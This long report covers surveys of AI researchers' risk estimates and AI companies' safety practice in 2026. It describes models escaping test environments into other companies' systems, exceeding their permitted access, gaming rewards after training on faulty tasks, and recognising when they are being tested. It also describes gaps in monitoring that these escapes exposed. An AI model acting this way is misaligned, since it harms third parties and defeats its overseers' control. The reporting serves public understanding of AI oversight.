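| Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | About 20,000 authors from six leading AI conferences and journals | 2,778 | 15% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 99,516 authors of AI papers posted online | 4,260 in the analysis | 7.6% started it, 4.3% are in the analysis |
| Field | Published 2025 | 1,090 people, mostly authors from one leading conference | 111 | 10% |
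| Field and colleagues | August–September 2025 | 182 researchers at AI companies, universities and elsewhere | 25 | 14% |

The main questions in all four studies are about AI in general. None of the studies has a question close to the one in the 2007 survey of American life scientists about whether someone could misuse the respondent's own research.

### A median of 5%

AI Impacts offered each respondent $50. It put most questions to a random subset of respondents so that it could ask more without making the survey longer for each person. Each respondent saw one of three versions of a question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

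| Cause of the disaster | Replies | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. The second row is odd because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than a disaster from AI of any kind. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the group's answers are inconsistent. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

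Wording had an even bigger effect on forecasts of progress. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116.

AI Impacts also found a median of 5% in 2016 and 2022. The median stayed the same in 2023, even though the forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task had moved 13 years earlier since the 2022 survey. This suggests that respondents' answers reflect a general attitude more than a calculation.

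About 68% of the researchers surveyed thought good outcomes from such machines were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Seventy per cent wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, but 55% of those asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

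### Was the question loaded?

The survey made headlines, and some of the people AI Impacts had invited disliked it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected their objections. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He complained that many were written from the viewpoint of people who expect doom, and that some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had not included the main conferences on AI ethics.

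Other critics noted that AI Impacts had received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that regards AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, told Scientific American that her colleagues' beliefs were more varied than people thought, and that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction.

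Dietterich is right that some questions assume such machines will exist, but the three versions in the table above don't. Their medians were as high as the median for the question that does assume it, so this assumption can't explain the 5%.

Grace replied to the critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people would not have known that extinction would come up. Few sceptics could have quit partway through, because 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so worried enthusiasts were not responsible for the result.

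This answers the charge that worried people inflated the figure, but it answers less well the possibility that people like Dietterich didn't respond, because checks on the 15% who replied can't establish what the other 85% would have said. AI Impacts later asked non-respondents to its 2024 round why they hadn't responded. Only 12 answered, and two of them said they disliked what such research might lead to.

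Because some respondents had barely considered the subject, 5% may simply be the number people write down for something unlikely but not absurd. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the danger fell by a factor of nearly a million when the question included examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Grace responds that someone who really meant one in a million would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that researchers who had thought hard about the subject gave similar or slightly higher figures.

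Grace thinks the forecasts are useful because they refute the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried, though she doesn't claim they are reliable. The survey refutes that idea well, even if the 5% figure is inaccurate. It is also unclear how much of the 5% refers to everyone dying and how much to people losing control of their future, which Grace accepts as a weakness.

### The one thing that worries them most

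O'Donovan and colleagues objected to asking researchers for probabilities at all, because this treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. Instead, they asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into about fifty categories.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
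| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control (making AI do what people want) | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

In the same survey, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them, and 9% thought the risks were greater. The corresponding figures in a 2023 survey of the British public were 57% and 28%. O'Donovan and colleagues consider their results a corrective to the attention that existential risk gets, and conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology.

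But researchers can rank extinction low among their worries and still give it a 5% chance. Suppose that 100 researchers all believe AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and a 90% chance of filling elections with fake videos. If a survey asks each of them for their biggest worry, all 100 may choose the videos and none extinction. They could also say that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, if they expected large benefits in the other 95% of cases.

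The two surveys had quite similar results. Of the eleven possible problems AI Impacts listed, false information worried the most respondents, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a study of 2,352 AI scientists in which the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits.

It is still strange to give extinction a 5% chance and worry more about fake videos. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people means 400 million expected deaths, so anyone who took their own figure literally and cared about severity as well as likelihood would probably put extinction first. Some respondents may have named a harm they could already see happening, or one they thought they could help prevent. Others probably never had much confidence in the 5% figure.

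The ranking depends partly on how finely the coders divided the answers. O'Donovan and colleagues had separate categories for existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, disempowerment and unspecified fears about safety. Together these made up at most 12% of answers, slightly more than malicious use. But nearly a quarter of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so everyday concerns about how people use AI were still much more common.

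Few researchers named competition as their main worry. International rivalry and conflict made up 0.2% of answers, the speed of development 1.6% and the pursuit of profit 3.2%. Researchers may see competition as a cause of other harms rather than a harm in itself, since a majority agreed the technology industry has too big a role in setting research priorities.

The UCL survey is the larger of the two but had a lower response rate. Its 7.6% rate counts everyone who started the questionnaire. O'Donovan and colleagues did not pay participants, and they excluded about a fifth of the completed questionnaires from their analysis because the consent form was not ticked. In AI Impacts' reply, Grace emphasises the difference between response rates of 4% and 15%. A higher response rate is better, other things being equal, but most people contacted for each survey did not take part.

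### What the least worried know

Severin Field surveyed far fewer people, but he looked for reasons behind the disagreement. Of his 111 respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because a danger can be overstated and still deserve attention.

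Field also asked how well people knew several ideas from AI safety research. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had heard only the name. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, which means methods of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. It was 63% for instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off.

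The least concerned respondents knew the least about ideas such as scalable oversight and instrumental convergence. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% believed that people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about 25 respondents were familiar with it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

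Field suspects that much scepticism comes from not having read the research. But worry could equally lead people to read about AI safety, and a person's job could explain both the worry and the reading. About 9% of respondents were safety researchers, who need to know AI safety terms for their work and were far less likely than other respondents to think the risks overstated. Most of these researchers had taken part in the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

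Field ran one test of cause and effect. He randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article, and asked for their opinions before and after they read it. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. Five minutes of reading is not the same as knowing a subject well, but the result does not support the idea that information would change sceptics' minds.

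Many respondents had evidently met the idea of instrumental convergence, or worked it out, without learning its name. Only 21% said they knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well, but 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

Even a random sample of 111 people would give the 77% a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and Field's sample was not random. Nine in ten of the people he emailed did not reply, and he acknowledges that those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. If so, the survey overstates both concern and knowledge, and the true gap in knowledge may be wider than he found.

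### Company researchers and university researchers

In 25 interviews, Field and colleagues asked about AI systems that do AI research. This question is closer to the researchers' own work, at least for those at companies trying to build such systems. Eleven of the interviewees worked or had worked for a frontier AI company, and nine were at universities. Twenty of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Field later wrote in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026) that researchers at the top companies worry more about automating their own job than any other.

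The number is weaker evidence than it seems, because seven of the interviewees came from a search for papers on this very subject, and others came through recommendations and personal connections. Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while those at universities more often expected major obstacles. All the company researchers interviewed said they regularly discussed the possibility of AI improving itself, but one PhD student doubted that most AI researchers even thought about it.

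Company researchers may know more, because they use the newest systems before anyone else. A former company researcher attributed the difference to "first-person experience of how fast things have gone", and recalled arguments from earlier years that had turned out to be false. O'Donovan and colleagues, however, draw on a theory from the sociology of science that the people closest to a technology are the least certain about it, and they believe their survey supports this. But more than three-quarters of their respondents worked at universities or research organisations, so many of them may not have been close to the newest systems.

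It is also possible that company researchers believed in rapid progress before they were hired. Some interviewees said "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies. Anyone who thought the project was hopeless would be unlikely to apply.

Workplace culture could also matter. A professor said that academic culture is sceptical, and that people who don't criticise appear not to know enough. A PhD student said that an academic who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company leaders, by contrast, encouraged such conversations. Sceptics added that companies have a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do, because they answer to investors. The interviews were anonymous, which should have made it easier to disagree with colleagues, but people also come to believe what their colleagues believe.

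To separate these explanations, someone would need to question the same people before and after they changed jobs. Four of the interviewees had left frontier companies, and their views on the path to automation were mixed, but four people are too few to settle the matter. Automation has advanced quickly since the interviews, as the company researchers expected. This is some evidence for closeness, because neither recruitment nor office culture would by itself have made them right. But the evidence concerns only the speed of progress, and someone can predict that correctly and still be wrong about the danger.

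People who work in industry are not generally more worried than others. In the UCL survey, they were more likely than others to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks. In Field's survey, industry respondents were slightly more inclined than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated. Both surveys included many kinds of company, so the concern in the interviews may be limited to the few companies that train the most capable models.

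The interviewees said more about rivalry than the UCL respondents did. Field and colleagues asked whether companies would release models that could greatly speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models to themselves, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend. People cited competition as a reason both to withhold models and to release them. In 12 interviews, they said that a company would keep a model private to avoid helping its rivals. In ten, they said that companies would need to release models to earn revenue and satisfy investors. One start-up founder said that "holding a model back is expensive".

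### How far the older answers have aged

The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal, and 27 years to solve a famous, long-standing problem. AI had done both by late 2026. Their forecasts of danger may be no better than their forecasts of progress, and the survey doesn't show whether the 5% was too high or too low.

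In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and 20 other researchers, some of them senior scientists at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, warned in a paper that automating AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which years of progress take only months. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that they urged governments to act. *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026), a Korean news report on the same paper, reports that the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from under 10% in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. It also reports that the share of the company's research and development tasks that AI completed with people only supervising rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

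Support for slowing AI development may also have grown. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In 2023, AI Impacts asked respondents what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current pace and 38% a faster one. The two results are hard to compare because the questions differed. AI Impacts asked about AI progress everywhere, told respondents to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, and didn't offer stopping as an answer. It also ran a survey in 2024, but had not published the results when Grace wrote her reply in October 2025.

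Some higher estimates of the danger come from people who chose to attend events about it. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields, polled at a meeting on existential risk, gave a median chance of 25% that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose its power before 2100. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard answered a version of the AI Impacts question before the event, with a median between 40% and 60%. These people may be better informed than the average AI researcher, but many of them attended because they were already worried. Neither figure shows that AI researchers in general have become five or ten times more pessimistic since 2023.

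The same caution applies to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement in which 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies said there was a real risk of AI developing faster than anyone could understand or control. That is far more insiders than any of these studies reached, but people who disagreed had no way to vote against it.

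## Safety practice at AI companies in 2026

Many of Anthropic's employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. Five months earlier, their company had withdrawn its own promise to pause.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework that required stricter safeguards at each higher level of capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards for the next level weren't ready in time. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the commitment as also covering the release of models. The commitment always had exceptions, at first for extreme emergencies and later for competition from less careful rivals.

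Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risks low. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company makes three promises that depend on its competitors.

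| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay until it is at least as safe as they are |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

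A model is "highly capable" if it could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

The table leaves out a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is when a company is under the most pressure to hurry. In that situation, Anthropic may go ahead. If it justifies this largely by the danger rivals already pose, it must publish a comparison with them and get approval from its board and from a trust that helps oversee the company.

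Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the danger was low, but the results didn't prove that the danger was high. Slower laboratory trials were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had called the highest standard of security for AI models "currently not possible", and thought that meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies.

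The policy itself puts more weight on competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" to Business Insider.

Competition seems to be the main reason Anthropic gave up the pause in its old policy. Ambiguous thresholds are a good reason to rewrite them, but not to drop the pause, and Anthropic says it had been adding safeguards whenever it was in doubt. If nobody could build a required safeguard, the old policy would have led to a pause, which was unacceptable mainly because rivals would have kept going. Anthropic was acting on a forecast, though, since it wrote that no such situation had yet arisen.

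In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any AI company's safety promises worthless. He asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* gives the company's side. One executive thought it made no sense to bind the company alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member preferred flexible responses to being tied to the mast. But people tie themselves to a mast because they expect to be tempted later, so the old promise would have mattered most in the kind of race that Anthropic now expected.

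### Less time for testers

In late July, people who test AI models for dangerous abilities told Axios, in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that some of them were getting far less time before a release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. They said they often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, which cut them off once they reached a usage limit. Some also couldn't afford the computing power for larger tests.

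In 2025, OpenAI defended its shorter testing times by saying that automated tests made the work faster. A daily limit on how many questions testers can ask a model weakens that defence. If the limit is 10,000, they can ask 210,000 questions in three weeks but only 30,000 in three days, however many people or programs they have.

The models were also becoming harder to assess. Many scored so highly on standard hacking tests that the results no longer distinguished between them. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, had been asked for a harder version that used serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about each flaw would have cost him $50,000 to $100,000, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments push up prices. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said that models were cheating more and learning to recognise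 tests. Testers then have to guess how a model would behave when there is no sign that it is being tested.

Axios blames the shorter testing times partly on the race to get models to market. Chan attributed them to companies giving access voluntarily, which means testers "have to stay on their good side". Both explanations may be right, because competition gives companies a reason to shorten the tests and no legal duty prevents them from doing so. It is not known how many testers complained, and Axios gives no figures for how common the problem was.

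Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, thought public release was no longer the important moment. A capable model with the wrong aims could do harm while its developer was still training or testing it, and by then several had done so.

### Models that left their tests

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models in a hacking test had escaped a closed environment and entered the systems of at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability. This is standard in such tests, but it makes safety depend more on the closed environment and on monitoring. Constantin (2026),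 in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that three of its models had entered the systems of three organisations. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026), although the models had been told in their instructions that they had no access.

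Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the settings of the test environment. It had monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally had only run automated checks on a sample of the records afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events, and the three incidents involved only six runs, so a random check of 1% of the 141,000 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of them. Live monitoring would have had plenty of time to work, because each run involved at least ten hours of activity.

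The first search missed an incident from January, which Anthropic disclosed in September. The company then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. It also corrected its July explanation, which had treated the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models' written reasoning kept describing the internet as part of a simulation. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It said it had been trying to disclose the incidents quickly and should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed.

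Meta reported an incident of its own in August, and Google has also disclosed one.

### Deadlines, rivals and underestimates

The best evidence that haste contributed comes from OpenAI. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report, describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the models escaped. They worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, the company added no precautions. The Times saw the messages, which makes this stronger evidence than the recollections of unhappy staff. The company may well have underestimated the model, as Pachocki said, but that explanation is less satisfying because employees had already warned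 executives.

A release date can create pressure even without a rival, as the Challenger launch showed. But Joshua Saxe, of the security company Abundant Security, blamed rivalry in OpenAI's case. He said its security was typical of a laboratory that had grown very fast and cared more about beating competitors than about strengthening its infrastructure. His remarks appear in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times report. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company takes every report seriously and had slowed some of its research.

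Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) weakens the case against competition. Some of OpenAI's staff were complaining about its security before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, while the company still had little commercial competition. Competition therefore didn't create the weakness, though it may have made it worse.

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and it had no product to launch or competitor to beat. The incident suggests that capable people can misjudge these models even without commercial pressure, though one case can't show how much more likely that pressure makes such mistakes.

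At Anthropic, the pace of work may have contributed less directly. Its models learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which they attempt huge numbers of tasks and training rewards the attempts that score well. By the spring of 2026, its staff were creating these tasks faster than they could check them. In some faulty tasks, cheating was the only way, or the easier way, to score well. To test the effect of such tasks, Anthropic trained a model on 80 of them and then put it through simulated hacking tests. The model tended to break out of its simulated environment and attack other systems, more so than Anthropic's ordinary models.

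Anthropic suspects that faulty tasks contributed to the real incidents, though it found no single cause. It did not say whether competition led its staff to produce tasks so quickly.

### Pauses and their price

After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for about two weeks. It then restarted many of the less risky runs, but its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. According to Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI запроваджує нові запобіжні заходи після витоку даних Hugging Face*, OpenAI denied that its new safeguards were a direct response to the incident. The company attributed them partly to the hacking ability of Astra, a model it had not yet released. Yet OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the incident and Astra as signs of growing risk.

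Monitoring was probably the most expensive safeguard. OpenAI now requires it for reinforcement learning on its most capable models, and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed. On the same chips, a ten-week run would take about twelve weeks, so a company that skips monitoring can finish sooner than one that doesn't.

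OpenAI again stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Its monitors had caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. By November, a model and its safeguards had to pass a safety review before employees could use it outside the research environment, and another before its public release. OpenAI said that it had postponed some releases, including GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards, and that asking for stronger evidence slows releases. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also postponed selling shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, though OpenAI was reportedly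 seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

Most of these steps followed an embarrassing failure. Anthropic took some of its steps before the summer. In February it discarded three days of training after a model began to game its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. None of this prevented the incidents, because Anthropic had overlooked tests run by outside partners.

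On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text and other data. Amodei wanted time to protect the finished model from theft and to make it more reliably do what people intend. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to safety work.

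*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Outsiders can't easily check whether the training would otherwise have started on time, and the announcement came eleven days after Anthropic's stock market debut. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the share sale raised $81 billion, which must make the delay easier to afford.

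The delay is nevertheless a clear case of unilateral restraint by Anthropic, which had said in February that it could not promise such restraint in a close race. Deciding to wait is easier than promising to, because Anthropic chose when to delay and for how long, and it can start training whenever it likes. A promise would have bound the company even if a rival were about to overtake it.

### Access for outside evaluators

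Anthropic let METR investigate the summer's incidents on far better terms than the testers had described in July. It promised METR a wide range of records, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and allowed employees to share confidential information with METR. The agreement runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend.

OpenAI said in November that outside parties test its most capable models and their protections against misuse. EconoTimes lists this testing among the steps before a public release. An evaluator who tests a model only at that stage may miss an earlier problem inside the company, such as a monitor that nobody had switched on.

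Anthropic's February policy lets the company redact the public versions of its risk reports, which assess the dangers of its models. Some redaction is hard to avoid, because a report could reveal methods rivals would copy or weaknesses attackers would use. But redaction also lets a company hide an embarrassing fact by calling it confidential. The policy partly addresses this by providing for outside reviewers who see nearly everything and comment publicly on whether the redactions are reasonable. They may not reveal confidential information but are otherwise free to criticise the company. Anthropic must arrange such a review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk.

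Anthropic chose to invite METR, so METR still depends on the company's goodwill, which was Chan's complaint in July. According to Ortutay, Amodei suggested in his November essay that legislation should provide for evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies, which would remove that dependence.

The incidents explain the METR agreement better than competition does, because a company worried only about its rivals would have little reason to let its staff share secrets with outsiders.

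### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now uses for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed that companies training or running the most capable models should have four layers of control:

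1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use, and that keep them from entering other people's systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that hears from all of these people and makes sure the company acts.

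Some of these layers might have helped earlier in the year. A team responsible for checking OpenAI's controls should have noticed that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. A board committee might have taken the two employees' warning more seriously than executives with a release date to meet did. The third layer, an outside auditor, is less reassuring. Anthropic's incidents happened in environments that an outside partner had built, so an auditor would have needed to examine that partner as well as Anthropic.

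The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord is voluntary and includes no penalties, though it allows for the measures to become law later. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

The accord comes closer to a common rule than anything the companies had signed before, but it binds only those that choose to keep it. In the two-developer example, both developers chose care because they would reliably be fined for haste. In contrast, a company that neglected the four layers would risk bad publicity and perhaps the president's displeasure, and no Chinese company signed. The accord also sets no limit on how fast the companies may develop new models, so Gan's model predicts that it will not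 slow the race. Each company decides for itself whether to slow down. In November, when some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic worried that their newest models were too dangerous to release, an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills (2026, *AI employees sound alarm*) that the company might hold back "even when it costs us".

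## The argument over slowing AI in 2026

As AI companies paused and restarted training in 2026, people inside and outside them argued about whether everyone should slow down together. Anthropic began that year's argument on 4 June, almost seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test.

### Anthropic's call for a way to pause

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark warn that AI systems able to design and train their own successors could arrive before most institutions are ready. They drew on company records showing that the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though they thought this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

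They also tested whether models could choose the next step in a research project. They found 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. A separate model, which was told how the session had ended, rated the suggestions from Anthropic's best model above what the researcher had done 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. This sample favours the models because it includes only moments when people had gone wrong. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

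Favaro and Clark thought slowing down would probably be good if it gave people more time to prepare, but could leave everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up. They therefore asked for "the option to slow or temporarily pause", which nobody yet has. Several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would need to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. Somebody would also have to decide what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if such a system existed and the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

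The hard part of slowing AI is checking that companies comply. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, it uses general-purpose equipment, and a company that cheated might take the lead. Governments have set up inspections for other technologies, including the missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but that took decades, and Favaro and Clark did not think the world had that long.

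Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) says the document calls on the major laboratories to slow down or pause, which is stronger than what Anthropic wrote. It also notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public only days before.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, suggested a simpler way to slow AI down, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. The laboratory with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, but everybody else could. Howard argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. That is wrong, because a rival could use the best model to build a better one, and the first laboratory could then do the same with the rival's. But the proposal would at least require the leader to give something up, whereas Anthropic was using its best model to speed up its own research. Howard does not want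 to slow AI down and made the proposal to make a point about consistency.

### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

Employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. Mowshowitz reprints the short letter in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories write that AI could greatly improve the future but might not. They note that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, after which AI might improve faster than anyone can understand or control. They argue that people may therefore need a way to gain time, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone at once do not exist. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

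The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They set no level of danger at which a slowdown should begin and did not mention extinction. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). This modesty helps to explain who signed. The heads of the leading companies had not signed the 2023 letter, which asked laboratories to stop for six months. Dario Amodei signed this one, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios.

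Mowshowitz quotes a rough count from the first evening, when 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and would have included many people who do not build models. Most employees also had less than a day to decide, so those who hadn't signed did not necessarily disagree.

Seventy signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* left public comments, giving quite different reasons for signing. Some were already frightened. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, feared every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown soon. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban.

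Others wanted a precaution they hoped never to use. Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, called deliberate pacing "heavy-handed" and possibly extreme, but argued that nobody could safely invent it during a crisis. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that an attempt at pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace was dangerous yet.

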